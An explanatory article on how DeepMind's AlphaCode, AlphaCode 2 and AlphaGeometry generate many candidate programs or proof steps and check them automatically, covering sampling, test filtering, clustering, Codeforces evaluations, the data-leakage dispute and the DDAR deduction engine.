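# AlphaCode and AlphaGeometry: generating many candidates and checking them automatically

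## What is a generate-and-verify system, and what do the two contests ask for?

AlphaCode and AlphaGeometry are artificial-intelligence systems from the research company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. AlphaCode writes programs for programming contests. AlphaGeometry proves theorems of the kind that appear at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes the first system, and *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the second. Both are generate-and-verify systems. A language model, a program trained to continue a text in a likely way, generates many candidates, and a separate program, the checker, accepts or rejects them. A candidate may be a whole program, a whole proof or a single step of a proof.

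The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. The answer isn't obvious, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. One of the factors must be smaller than 93, since 93 × 93 is more than 8,633. A program could therefore draw whole numbers from 2 to 92 at random and divide 8,633 by each, and it would draw 89 about once in 91 tries. With a 600-digit number, the same approach would take far too long. Large searches like this need better guesses, and in AlphaCode and AlphaGeometry a language model supplies them.

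Accounts of generate-and-verify systems often conflate three jobs: generating candidates, checking each one to accept or reject it, and selecting which to submit when more pass the available checks than the rules allow. AlphaCode has to select heavily because it may submit only ten programs per problem, and thousands often pass the tests it can run beforehand. The factoring program can skip this step, since any pair that passes the multiplication check is an answer.

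How much selecting remains depends on the checker. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong candidate, and complete if it never rejects a right one. A wrong candidate that the checker accepts is a false positive. Multiplication is both sound and complete, but neither contest offers a checker that is. A deduction engine, a program that derives new facts from given ones by fixed rules, is complete in a related sense if it can prove every true statement it can express.

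### A programming contest

Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests with tens of thousands of participants. Under the default rules that its founder, MikeMirzayanov, posted around 2012, a round lasts two hours and has five problems, though organisers may change both. A contestant reads a problem statement, writes a complete program and sends it to a server, which runs it on tests. The statement describes the task, the format of input and output, and the limits on time and memory. It also gives a few example tests, each consisting of an input and its correct output.

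Li and colleagues illustrate the format with a problem of medium difficulty called Backspace. The program reads two strings of lowercase letters, *s* and *t*. Someone types *s* letter by letter, but may press Backspace instead of typing any of the letters. Each press deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must print YES if the result can be *t*, and NO otherwise. In the four example pairs, "ababa" can become "ba" and "aababa" can become "ababa", but "ababa" cannot become "bb" and "aaa" cannot become "aaaa".

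A program that prints YES exactly when *t* is the tail end of *s* gets all four pairs right, but it is wrong. Its YES answers are correct, since pressing Backspace in place of every earlier letter leaves just the tail. But it prints NO for "abcd" and "ad", although one can get "ad" by typing *a*, typing *b*, pressing Backspace in place of *c* and typing *d*. The example tests are therefore not sound, and adding more tests would only make wrong programs pass less often. Completeness depends on how the judge compares outputs. The Backspace problem allows "YES", "yes" and "Yes", so a judge that required capitals would reject correct programs.

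A program must also be fast. Backspace has a two-second time limit, and a string can have up to 100,000 letters. A program that tried every way of pressing the key would have to check at most 64 possibilities on the longest example, but on a string of the maximum length the number of possibilities would have about 30,000 digits. The program would pass the example tests but be too slow to pass the contest's.

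The judge therefore has a larger set of hidden tests. During a standard round the server runs only some of them, the pretests, and it runs the full set after the round ends. A contestant who has passed the pretests on a problem can also look for false positives by locking that solution and reading other people's programs, and earns 100 points for proposing an input that breaks one of them.

Wrong submissions cost points. According to a scoring guide by the Codeforces user djm03178, a problem with an initial value of *x* points, solved in minute *t* of a round of *d* minutes after *w* wrong submissions, brings

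$$\max\left(0.3x,\; x - \left\lfloor \frac{120\,x\,t}{250\,d} \right\rfloor - 50w\right)$$

points. A 1,000-point problem solved after 30 minutes of a two-hour round, with two failures on the way, is worth 780. With nine failures it is worth 430. In the site's other kind of rated round, each failure adds ten minutes to the contestant's time. A system that sent in every program it wrote would be playing a different game from the human contestants, and Li and colleagues set their limit of ten submissions to imitate the penalty.

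Contest results determine each contestant's rating. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015) describes the rating as an extension of Elo, the chess rating, to contests with many players. A contestant rated 200 points above another has about a 75% chance of finishing ahead, and a 400-point lead raises that to about 90%. Machines have since outscored the best humans on at least one set of contest problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a score of 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. The top human scored 498.27.

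Running a program on a test takes seconds at most, but the space of possible programs is enormous. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. AlphaCode's vocabulary has 8,000 tokens and a program can be up to 768 tokens long, so the number of possible sequences has almost 3,000 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish. The bigger problem is that there is little sign when the search is close to a correct program, because changing one character can alter everything a program does, and it is hard to tell whether a wrong program is a useful start.

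### An olympiad geometry problem

The IMO sets six problems over two days, and human graders mark each out of seven. A geometry problem describes a diagram in words, states some facts about it (the premises) and gives a fact to prove (the goal). Trinh and colleagues explain their system using a very easy problem, which is to prove that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal in a triangle *ABC* whose sides *AB* and *AC* are equal.

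AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, DDAR, derives every fact it can from the premise but does not reach the goal. The language model then adds a point *D*, the midpoint of *BC*. Triangles *ABD* and *ACD* now have three pairs of equal sides, since *AB* equals *AC*, *BD* equals *DC*, and they share *AD*. Angles *ABD* and *ACD* are therefore equal, and because *B*, *D* and *C* lie on one line, these are the angles *ABC* and *ACB* in the goal. *D* is an auxiliary construction, which is a point, line or circle that is not in the problem and that the solver adds to make a proof possible.

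Auxiliary constructions make the search large. A solver may add any point to the plane, so there is no limit to the possible next moves, and each added point makes new constructions possible. AlphaGeometry's proof of the third problem of the 2015 IMO uses three auxiliary points. Even a solver that considered only 1,000 constructions at each step would face a billion ways to add three. Testing one construction takes little computation by comparison. The solver adds the point, reruns the engine and checks whether the derived facts include the goal.

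Unlike a test suite, which can accept a wrong program, this checker is sound. Every fact the engine derives follows by a rule from earlier facts, so a proof it finds is correct if the rules are valid and the formal version of the problem is faithful. The search ends at the first proof, so there is no selection step. But the engine is not complete. It may stop short of the goal because the added point is useless or because its rules are too weak to use the right point, and its output is the same in both cases.

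AlphaGeometry's language also cannot express some problems and proofs. It lacks complex numbers, which many human solutions use, and it cannot state geometric inequalities. Excluding combinatorial problems, Trinh and colleagues could translate 75% of the IMO's geometry problems since 2000, which gave them a test set of 30. General-purpose proof checkers such as Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs line by line, can express far more, but they too accept a correct human proof only after someone has rewritten it in their language.

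### Earlier searches for programs and proofs

Computer scientists have worked on both problems for decades, and each field had to find ways to reduce the search. Program synthesis is the attempt to make computers write programs from a description of the task. Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, trace one branch of it to Cordell Green, who in 1969 treated writing a program as proving a theorem. The theorem is that every input has an output that stands in the required relation to it, and a constructive proof of this yields the program. The program is correct by construction, but someone must first state the required relation exactly in logic, which can be as hard as writing the code.

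In another branch, the user gives only examples of inputs and outputs, and the system searches for a program that fits them. A familiar product is FlashFill, the Excel feature that completes a column of text after the user has typed an example or two. Li and colleagues point out that finding a program that passes a contest's example tests is this same classic task. Its weakness, as the tail-end program showed, is that many programs fit a few examples, but the user meant only one. Earlier systems kept the search manageable mostly by using small purpose-built languages or writing short snippets.

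Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which had some 20,000 instructions and ran on an IBM 704, proved its first theorem in the spring of 1959, according to *Empirical explorations of the geometry theorem machine* (1960). It went on to solve a large number of problems from high-school textbooks and examinations. The program worked backwards from the goal and discarded intermediate statements that were false in a diagram, so it was already checking candidate steps with little computation.

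Later provers split into two families. The algebraic family, best known for Wu's method, gives every point coordinates and turns the theorem into a question about polynomial equations. In theory it can decide any statement of equality, including all 30 problems in the test set of Trinh and colleagues. In practice it is slow and uses a lot of memory, and with 48 hours per problem it solved ten. *Proof-checking Euclid* (2017) notes that the method can need polynomials with hundreds of variables, which no human can follow, and that it cannot handle inequalities or the order of points on a line.

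*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) recounts how the other family, which searches for proofs step by step with geometric rules, has moved closer to the way people work. Its proofs are readable, but it isn't guaranteed to find one. It relied on recipes written by hand for auxiliary constructions, so it could add only the points its makers had thought of. One set by Shang-Ching Chou and colleagues had 18 recipes. In one of them, if *OA* and *OB* are perpendicular and equal, the solver extends *AO* beyond *O* to a point *C* with *OC* = *OA*.

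### Many samples from one language model

Language models can generate candidate programs without hand-written recipes. Given a text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In sampling, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can give a different program each time.

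A setting called temperature controls how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. The model computes a score for each token, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 94% and 6%, and at temperature 2 they become 67% and 33%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token. This is called greedy decoding, and it gives one fixed answer per prompt, so sampling again produces no new candidates.

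In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's Codex model on public Python code and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 small hand-written problems with unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the tests on 70.2%. The best temperature rose with the number of samples: for one of the smaller models it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred. A single sample should be the model's safest guess, but only one of a hundred has to be right, so more variety is worth some loss of average quality.

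The measure behind these figures is pass@k, the share of problems solved if all *k* candidates may be submitted. If each sample is right with probability *p*, at least one of *k* is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. On one HumanEval problem, which asks for a function to undo a simple scrambling of letters, Codex succeeded with probability 0.005. A hundred samples raise that to about 39%. Since nobody knows *p* in advance, Chen and colleagues drew *n* = 200 samples per problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and averaged over all problems the quantity

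$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible batches of *k* samples that contain no correct one. Substituting *c*/*n* for *p* in the simpler formula would give an estimate that is too low on average. The measure is still standard. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it with *k* = 1 and greedy decoding.

But pass@k doesn't measure how well a system selects among its samples. It assumes an oracle that sees the hidden tests and picks the right program. Chen and colleagues tested selection without an oracle, using a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions. That model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples and the oracle. When they instead submitted the one sample of the 100 to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%.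 So on a third of the problems, the model had written a correct program but this rule picked a wrong one.

Li and colleagues therefore judged AlphaCode mainly by 10@k, the share of problems solved if the system draws *k* candidates but may submit only ten. It must choose the ten using only information a human contestant could see, which includes the example tests but not the hidden ones. For the same candidates, pass@k is an upper bound on 10@k, and the gap between them is the share of problems for which the system drew a correct candidate but didn't submit one.

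## How did AlphaCode pick ten programs out of a million?

Li and colleagues first trained a language model to write plausible contest programs, because random programs would almost never solve a contest problem. For each problem, they used the model to generate up to a million programs, discarded those that failed the example tests, grouped the rest by their outputs and submitted at most ten.

### Training the model

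In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learned general programming from 715.1 GB of public code on GitHub. Li and colleagues took the snapshot on 14 July 2021. It covers twelve languages, and about 40% of it is C++. They removed duplicates, as well as files larger than 1 MB or with lines longer than 1,000 characters, which are usually generated by other programs. They then cut each file at a random point and trained the model to predict the second part from the first, token by token.

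The AlphaCode team built models of five sizes, from about 300 million to 41 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each model, an encoder reads the problem statement and a decoder writes the program. Because the team planned to generate a huge number of programs, they changed the network to use less memory while writing. With this change, a model with about one billion parameters wrote 4.74 programs per second on each chip, compared with 0.37 for the standard design, and solved about as many problems.

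A one-billion-parameter model pre-trained only on GitHub code solved none of the 117 contest problems that the team had set aside for validation, even with 13,000 tries at each. The team therefore fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, on CodeContests, a dataset they had assembled mostly from Codeforces. The dataset's training part has 13,328 problems, each with an average of about 920 human submissions in C++, Python and Java.

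Almost two-thirds of those submissions are wrong. To train on them without teaching the model to write wrong programs, the team added a line at the top of each problem statement marking the submission as correct or incorrect. When they sampled from the model, they always set that line to "CORRECT SOLUTION". They also trained the model to predict whether a submission was correct, but didn't use these predictions when sampling. Together, the two changes raised the one-billion-parameter model's 10@1,000 from 6.8% to 10.6%.

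The other important change was to the training objective. In ordinary training, every token of every human solution pulls on the parameters, and the pull is strongest where the model gave the token a low probability. The model ends up spreading its probability over all the ways people have solved a problem, including the odd ones. A contestant needs only one right program, so a model that writes one kind of solution well is worth more than a model that half-covers twenty. The team adapted an existing method called GOLD, which multiplies the pull of each token *s* by the probability *P*(*s*) that the model already gives it:

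$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{GOLD}} = -\sum_{s} P(s)\, \nabla \log P(s)$$

Without the factor *P*(*s*), this is the ordinary objective. In practice, AlphaCode's training used the square root of *P*(*s*) as the weight, with a floor of 0.05 to keep training stable. A token with probability 0.81 gets a weight of 0.9, and a token with probability 0.01 gets 0.1. The model therefore learns mostly from solutions it was already close to writing. GOLD raised 10@1,000 from 10.6% to 12.4%.

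In an early training run, the model's predictions of unseen human solutions began to get worse after about 50,000 steps, which is normally a reason to stop training. But the share of problems it solved kept rising well past that point. Li and colleagues suspect that the model was shifting probability from unusual solutions to typical ones, which hurts prediction but helps it get one program right.

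### A million different attempts

Drawing a million samples helps only if they differ. Li and colleagues had the model write half of them in Python and half in C++. They also varied the tags and difficulty rating in the prompt. On Codeforces, tags name a suitable technique, such as "greedy" or "dp" (dynamic programming), and ratings run from 800 to 3500. The site shows neither during a contest, so the team chose them at random for each sample.

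The tags affect which solutions the model writes. One validation problem, Gregor and Cryptography, gives a prime number *P* and requires two different numbers, between 2 and *P*, that leave the same remainder when *P* is divided by each. A program can search for such a pair or just print 2 and *P* − 1, since any prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either. The model solved the problem 9 times in 2,048 samples with the tag "brute force" and 29 times with "number theory", which also made it four times as likely to write the short solution without any search.

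Giving each sample its own random tags worked as well as giving every sample the true tags. With 1,024 samples and ten submissions, the one-billion-parameter model solved 13.5% of the validation problems with random tags and 13.3% with the true ones. It solved 11.9% when all samples for a problem shared one random set. A wrong tag wastes a sample, but AlphaCode can tolerate many wrong tags when it generates a million samples.

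The team sampled at a temperature of 0.25. They had divided the model's scores by 0.2 during fine-tuning, so sampling at 0.25 gives slightly more variety than the model was trained for. The setting therefore isn't comparable to the 0.8 that suited Codex for a hundred samples.

### The example tests as a filter

The system runs every sample on the example tests in the problem statement and discards those that fail. This removes about 99% of samples. For the 41-billion-parameter model, an average of 0.73% of samples passed, and the rate varied greatly between problems. On about 8% of the validation problems, none of a million samples passed.

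Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, objected that the whole method depends on these printed examples. He argued that human contestants could mostly manage without them, but that AlphaCode's success rate would drop by a factor of about 100. That factor is roughly right for a hard problem, where correct programs are rare and the filter makes them a hundred times more common among the candidates, but it is much too large for easy problems. On a validation problem called Mocha and Math, about 12% of the one-billion-parameter model's samples were correct, so ten random picks would include a correct one about 72% of the time without filtering. Davis's general point still holds, because the examples are AlphaCode's only evidence about what a right answer looks like.

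Davis also worried about length, reasoning that if a 20-line program takes a million samples, a 200-line program might take 10<sup>60</sup>. The estimate assumes that each 20-line stretch has the same, independent odds of being correct, and he noted that only an experiment could confirm it.

### Grouping the survivors by what they do

Filtering can still leave thousands of programs, sometimes tens of thousands. Many of them do the same thing and differ only in details such as variable names or how a loop is written. If AlphaCode submitted ten at random, several might make the same mistake.

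Li and colleagues ran the programs on further inputs to find out which ones really differ. They trained a second model, starting from the same GitHub pre-training, to read a problem statement and write test inputs for it. For each problem, the system runs up to 8,192 surviving programs on 50 of these inputs and puts two programs in the same cluster if all their outputs agree. This clustering doesn't need the correct outputs, which nobody has during a contest. Some of the generated inputs break the problem's rules, but even those can help tell programs apart.

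Take the Backspace problem again, where the program must decide whether typing *s* can produce *t*. AlphaCode's published solution works from the ends of both strings. If the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair. If they don't, it drops two letters from *s*, because pressing Backspace instead of a letter also deletes the letter before it. The wrong tail-end program also passes all the example tests, and so does one that prints YES when *t* occurs anywhere in *s* as an unbroken piece. Three further inputs are enough to separate all three:

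| Program prints YES if | "abcd" to "ad" | "abc" to "a" | "ab" to "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| letters match from the end, dropping two at each mismatch (correct) | YES | YES | NO |
| *t* is the tail end of *s* | NO | NO | NO |
| *t* is an unbroken piece of *s* | NO | YES | YES |

Every correct program for Backspace produces the first row, however it is written. The system submits one program from the largest cluster, then one from the second largest, and so on up to ten. If there are fewer than ten clusters, it goes back to the largest and picks a program it hasn't submitted yet.

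Li and colleagues tried different orders and found that largest first worked best. They guessed that this was because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike. *UCoder* (2025) later made this idea more precise, summarizing it as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse" and stating it as a theorem about clusters. Its clusters are coarser than AlphaCode's because they record only whether a program passes or fails each test. Two programs that fail the same test with different outputs can end up in the same cluster, but AlphaCode's method would separate them.

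*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the correct cluster becomes the largest with enough samples and inputs, if the programs are drawn independently and run on random inputs. The chance that a wrong program matches any particular wrong pattern of outputs shrinks exponentially as inputs are added, while correct programs always match each other. The proof's weak point is that many samples may misread the problem in the same way. They then give the same wrong outputs, and adding inputs won't separate them.

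In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) measured how well the size of a cluster predicts whether its programs are correct. They drew 100 programs per problem from two language models, clustered them and gave an answer only if the largest cluster held a large enough share of the programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style problems, this cut the share of wrong answers among those given from about 65% to 2%. They read through the remaining mistakes and found that all came from misread problem statements. A stricter threshold eliminated wrong answers, but the system then answered only 15.6% of the problems.

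If two programs disagree on a fraction *δ* of inputs, the probability that they agree on all of *m* random inputs is (1 − *δ*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With AlphaCode's 50 inputs, a disagreement on 10% of inputs goes undetected about 0.5% of the time, and a disagreement on 1% of inputs about 61% of the time. A program that is wrong only in rare cases will therefore often share a cluster with correct programs. A correct but slow program will too, if the inputs are short.

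Clustering can also separate correct programs when a problem accepts several answers. If any valid arrangement will do, for example, two correct programs may print different ones and land in different clusters. Ravuri and Amarasinghe leave such problems out, but Li and colleagues couldn't, because about a quarter of their validation problems accept several answers.

### A worked example

Suppose the model draws 1,000,000 programs for a problem, 7,000 of them pass the example tests, and 10 are right. (The numbers are invented, but the share that passes is close to the real average.) Ten random picks from the whole million would include a right program about once in 10,000 tries. Ten random picks from the 7,000 do so with probability

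$$1 - \binom{6990}{10} \Big/ \binom{7000}{10} \approx 1.4\%.$$

The filter has improved the odds about 140-fold, and they are still poor.

Now suppose that the 6,990 wrong programs form six clusters of 3,000, 1,500, 900, 500, 200 and 50, each produced by a common mistake, and 280 clusters of three. The ten right programs form one more cluster, which makes 287 in all. If the system picked ten clusters at random, it would hit the right one with probability 10/287, or about 3.5%, so avoiding duplicates helps only a little. If it instead submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, the seventh submission would be certain to solve the problem, because the right cluster is the seventh largest. A human contestant would lose 300 points for the six wrong submissions before it under the standard Codeforces scoring.

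Success is certain in this example only because of the invented cluster sizes. If ten of the common mistakes had clusters of more than ten programs, the system would never pick from the right cluster, and it would do worse than random picking, which has a 1.4% chance of success. Clustering therefore relies on fewer than ten mistakes being more common than the right answer. The right cluster may also contain wrong programs. If 30 programs with a rare bug join the ten right ones, that cluster is still the seventh largest, but a random pick from it is right only a quarter of the time.

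The gain is smaller on real problems than in this example. With 100,000 samples per problem, clustering raised the largest model's solve rate on the test set from 27.7% to 29.6%.

### Ten contests on Codeforces

Li and colleagues simulated taking part in all ten Codeforces contests from 1 to 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. The contests were already over. They pooled samples from the 41-billion-parameter model and a 9-billion-parameter one, and assumed that 7,500 of Google's AI chips drew samples throughout each contest. For each problem, they made submissions at up to three points. These came after 12, 60 and 108 minutes, plus two minutes each time for clustering, or sooner if enough samples passed the example tests.

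DeepMind ran the evaluation three times. On average, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode. *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) describes this as about the level of the median competitor. With the limit of ten submissions per problem, the system solved 15 to 18 problems per run across the ten contests, using an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. The hardest of these were easy or middling by the site's standards. It solved one problem rated 1800, but only in a run without the limit, after 91 wrong submissions.

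The second and third runs reused the samples from the first. The team only shuffled them, generated new inputs for clustering and made new random picks within clusters. On average, 60.3% of participants ranked ahead of AlphaCode in the first run, 50.8% in the second and 51.9% in the third. Random differences in selection from the same pool of programs therefore changed this average by up to 9.5 percentage points.

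Speed affected AlphaCode's rank even more. If it had submitted every solution immediately, 48.4% of participants would have ranked above it, compared with 77.2% under the largest possible time penalty. In one contest it solved a single problem, an easy one, after two minutes, and 46.3% of participants did better. If it had submitted the same solution at the end of the contest, 95.7% would have done better. The simulated times depend on the number of chips, so the headline rank reflects the hardware as well as the model.

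From the ten results, the team estimated that AlphaCode would have a Codeforces rating of 1238, higher than 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. This seems to conflict with its rank below the median in the contests. Li and colleagues think this is because stronger contestants compete more often, so the field in a typical contest is better than the user base as a whole.

The AlphaCode team also disclosed an advantage that nobody could have during a live contest. Where a problem allows several answers, the printed example may show one that few programs would produce, so the filter would reject correct programs. The team replaced such examples with the answer that most human solutions give. This affected about five of the 23 different problems that AlphaCode solved over all three runs, including those that took more than ten submissions.

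Davis warned against concluding that AlphaCode matched the average programmer, as one headline claimed, and pointed out that DeepMind never said this. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, had been sceptical because contestants have to invent an algorithm as well as implement it. He said afterwards that AlphaCode performed "at the level of a promising new competitor".

### Did the model copy its programs?

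A model trained on so much code might solve new problems by copying programs from its training data. To guard against this, Li and colleagues split the data by date. All training data was public by 14 July 2021, and every validation and test problem appeared later. To check that this was enough, they submitted one solution from each training problem to the validation problems. These solved none of the validation problems, but when they split the problems at random instead, the same method solved 4.1%.

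AlphaCode could still have combined long pieces of code from its training data. The team took 50 C++ and 50 Python solutions that AlphaCode had written for 16 validation problems, and found the longest run of characters that each shared with any training program. They did the same for human solutions to those problems. AlphaCode's shared runs were slightly longer on average, but about 3% of human solutions shared a run of more than 600 characters with a program in CodeContests, against fewer than 1% of AlphaCode's. Most of the shared text was routine code for reading input. The team also examined 50 AlphaCode solutions by hand, splitting each into the pieces it shared with the training data, and found no case in which the model had copied the core logic.

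The effects of rewording a problem are also evidence against recitation. On one set of problems, 17.1% of the one-billion-parameter model's samples were correct. When the researchers changed the statement to ask for the opposite, only 0.1% still solved the original problem, and when they left out essential details, 0.03% did. With a wordier statement, 19.4% were correct. If the model had been matching keywords to stored programs, changing the meaning would have had much less effect.

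An independent team, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022), came to a similar view in *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*. They compared 44 correct AlphaCode programs for 22 problems with 31,736 human solutions to the same problems. They split each program into overlapping groups of three tokens and measured the share of groups that two programs had in common, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The human program most similar to each AlphaCode program scored 0.56 on average in C++ and 0.50 in Python. Four AlphaCode programs were identical to human ones, all for problems rated 800, the easiest level on the site.

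Lertbanjongngam and colleagues conclude that AlphaCode probably doesn't clone its training data directly, but mixes pieces from many human programs. Their comparison can't establish that it mixes pieces, because the human programs they compared solve problems that appeared after AlphaCode's training data ends. The model can't have copied those programs. Where the code matches, AlphaCode and a person wrote it independently, which is easy when the correct program has only a few lines.

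### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor that follows the same sequence of steps but replaces most of the components. It starts from Gemini Pro, a general language model that Google had just released. The team fine-tuned it with GOLD on an enlarged version of CodeContests, with about 15,000 problems and 30 million human programs, and then briefly on a smaller, higher-quality set. They repeated the fine-tuning with different settings to get a family of models, and split the budget of up to a million samples evenly among them to get more varied programs. Each sample also gets a random temperature, tags and rating. All samples are in C++, because the team found them better than the Python ones.

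The example tests remove about 95% of the samples, which leaves some 50,000 per problem. The system clusters these on generated inputs as before and keeps the ten largest clusters. The original AlphaCode took any program from a cluster, but AlphaCode 2 uses a second fine-tuned Gemini Pro to score each program from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be correct. It then submits the highest-scoring program in each cluster. In the worked example, where 30 slightly wrong programs had joined the ten right ones, a scoring model that could detect the rare bug would turn a one-in-four chance into a near certainty. It couldn't help if the cluster containing the right programs was too small to be among the ten.

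Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on twelve past Codeforces contests with more than 8,000 participants each. It solved 43% of the 77 problems within ten submissions, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. The estimated rank rose from better than 46% of participants to better than 85%. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples per problem to match the original's performance with a million. This weakens Davis's extrapolation to long programs, because the chance that a sample is correct depends heavily on the model. When a person supplied additional properties for the filter to check, the rank rose above the 90th percentile.

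The Codeforces user Chilli reconstructed the evaluation by finding the accounts that had submitted AlphaCode 2's programs, such as "purringgrattini" and "huskyjackrabbit". He worked through one full run on eleven of the twelve contests. He too found that it solved 43% of the problems, and he estimated a rating of about 1630, some 400 points above the first AlphaCode. But he had reservations about the contests used. Eleven of the twelve were in Division 2, the easier kind. The team ran the tests in October and November but used no contest later than June, skipping at least one held in between. Codeforces had also declared one of the twelve unrated halfway through, after which many contestants had probably stopped trying.

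He also noticed that the accounts submitted many wrong programs, all of which must have passed the example tests. One problem rated 1200 went unsolved in every run despite many attempts, and he guessed that its examples ruled out too few wrong programs. Later systems need far less trial and error. Simon Willison reported that at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's models solved 11 of 12 problems on the first submission.

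### Had AlphaCode 2 seen the answers?

All but one of the problems that AlphaCode 2 solved in Chilli's reconstruction were rated 2200 or lower. The exception was The Maximum Prefix, rated 3200, which Google used in the video that presented the system. Within hours, Codeforces users were comparing AlphaCode 2's program with the official written solution, which the site had published months before. The central loops had the same structure and even the same variable names, while the human solutions they checked from the contest looked quite different. Many concluded that the model had trained on the answer, a fault known as data leakage.

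Rémi Leblond, who led the project, replied that the team had held out every problem in the evaluation. He wrote that the fine-tuning data ended well before the contest, and that a search of the pre-training data had found neither the problem nor its solutions nor the official explanation. Gemini Pro couldn't solve the problem before fine-tuning. Even afterwards, very few of its samples were correct, at a rate several orders of magnitude lower than on training problems.

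Leblond had explanations for the suspicious features too. The accepted programs resembled each other because they came from the same cluster. The system solved the problem on its first submission because the problem's example test is unusually thorough, so a program that passes it is probably correct. Dynamic programming, the technique that solves the problem, also tends to produce code that looks alike. One Codeforces user added that when a solution is this short, some correct programs are bound to be nearly identical.

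The critics also pointed to a helper function in AlphaCode 2's programs for one problem. It came from one contestant's personal template and was named after him. The template dates from 2022, so AlphaCode 2 could have seen it in a training set that ends before the contests of 2023. But the critics found it odd that the function appeared only on that problem, which was also the only one this contestant had solved during its contest.

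The strongest evidence against widespread leakage is the team's report that AlphaCode 2 solves nearly 100% of the problems it trained on. If its training data had included the twelve contests, it should have solved almost all of the 77 problems, but it solved 33. A single solution could still have slipped in through a copy on the web, but one case would hardly change the result. Without the problem The Maximum Prefix, the share of problems solved falls from 43% to 42%.

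Several users, including Chilli, asked Google DeepMind to enter AlphaCode 2 in live contests, where the problems are new to everyone. The team had instead used contests that were months old, so it had to argue that the model had not already seen the problems by citing searches of training data that outsiders could not inspect.

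## How did AlphaGeometry prove olympiad theorems?

AlphaCode's checker only accepts or rejects finished programs, whereas AlphaGeometry's checker, the deduction engine DDAR, does nearly all of the proving itself. The language model only suggests points to add to the diagram. *AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024) reports that the system's proof of the third problem of the 2015 IMO has 109 logical steps, and that the model contributed only three points to it.

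### Facts, rules and equations

DDAR expresses every fact in terms of named points. Sicca, Xia and colleagues, who rebuilt the engine to make it easier to use, describe a fact in *Newclid* (2024) as a relation followed by the points it relates. For example, "cong a b c d" means that segment *ab* is as long as segment *cd*, and "cyclic a b c d" means that the four points lie on one circle. The goal of a problem is a fact of the same kind.

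A rule has the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one". For example, if *AB* is perpendicular to *BC* and *M* is the midpoint of *AC*, then *M* is as far from *A* as from *B*. The engine looks for points in the diagram that meet all of a rule's conditions and adds the conclusion to its list of facts. It goes through all the rules this way, then repeats the process with the longer list until a full round adds nothing. The final list, called the deduction closure, contains everything the rules can derive from the premises.

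Most of the engine's work is finding where a rule applies. For a rule that compares two triangles, ten points give 720 ways to pick three corners in order, and so 518,400 ordered pairs of triangles. An eleventh point raises the number of pairs to 980,100. Clever programming avoids checking most of them, but each new point still makes the engine slower.

Geometry proofs also contain long chains of equal angles or equal ratios, which such rules handle badly. DDAR passes these to a second component that does linear algebra. For angles, its unknowns are the slopes of lines, where *s*(*AB*) is the angle between the line *AB* and a fixed horizontal direction. Suppose that *AB* and *CD* are both perpendicular to *EF*. Then

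$$s(AB) - s(EF) = \tfrac{\pi}{2}, \qquad s(CD) - s(EF) = \tfrac{\pi}{2},$$

and subtracting one equation from the other gives *s*(*AB*) = *s*(*CD*), so the two lines are parallel. The engine counts slopes modulo π, because a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line.

Ratios aren't linear, but their logarithms are. The fact that *AB* : *CD* equals *EF* : *GH* becomes log *AB* − log *CD* = log *EF* − log *GH*. An example that Trinh and colleagues use for the algebra works well with lengths. Let *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* be the logarithms of five lengths, with *a* − *b* = *b* − *c*, *d* − *c* = *a* − *d* and *b* − *c* = *c* − *e*. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, turns these into

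$$a = 1.5d - 0.5e, \qquad b = d, \qquad c = 0.5d + 0.5e.$$

So the second and fourth lengths are equal, although this is not one of the three premises. For example, lengths of 16, 8, 4, 8 and 2 satisfy all three. The engine then checks every pair, triple and quadruple of unknowns for new equalities. Here it would also find that *a* − *b* = *c* − *e*, which for these lengths means 16 : 8 = 4 : 2.

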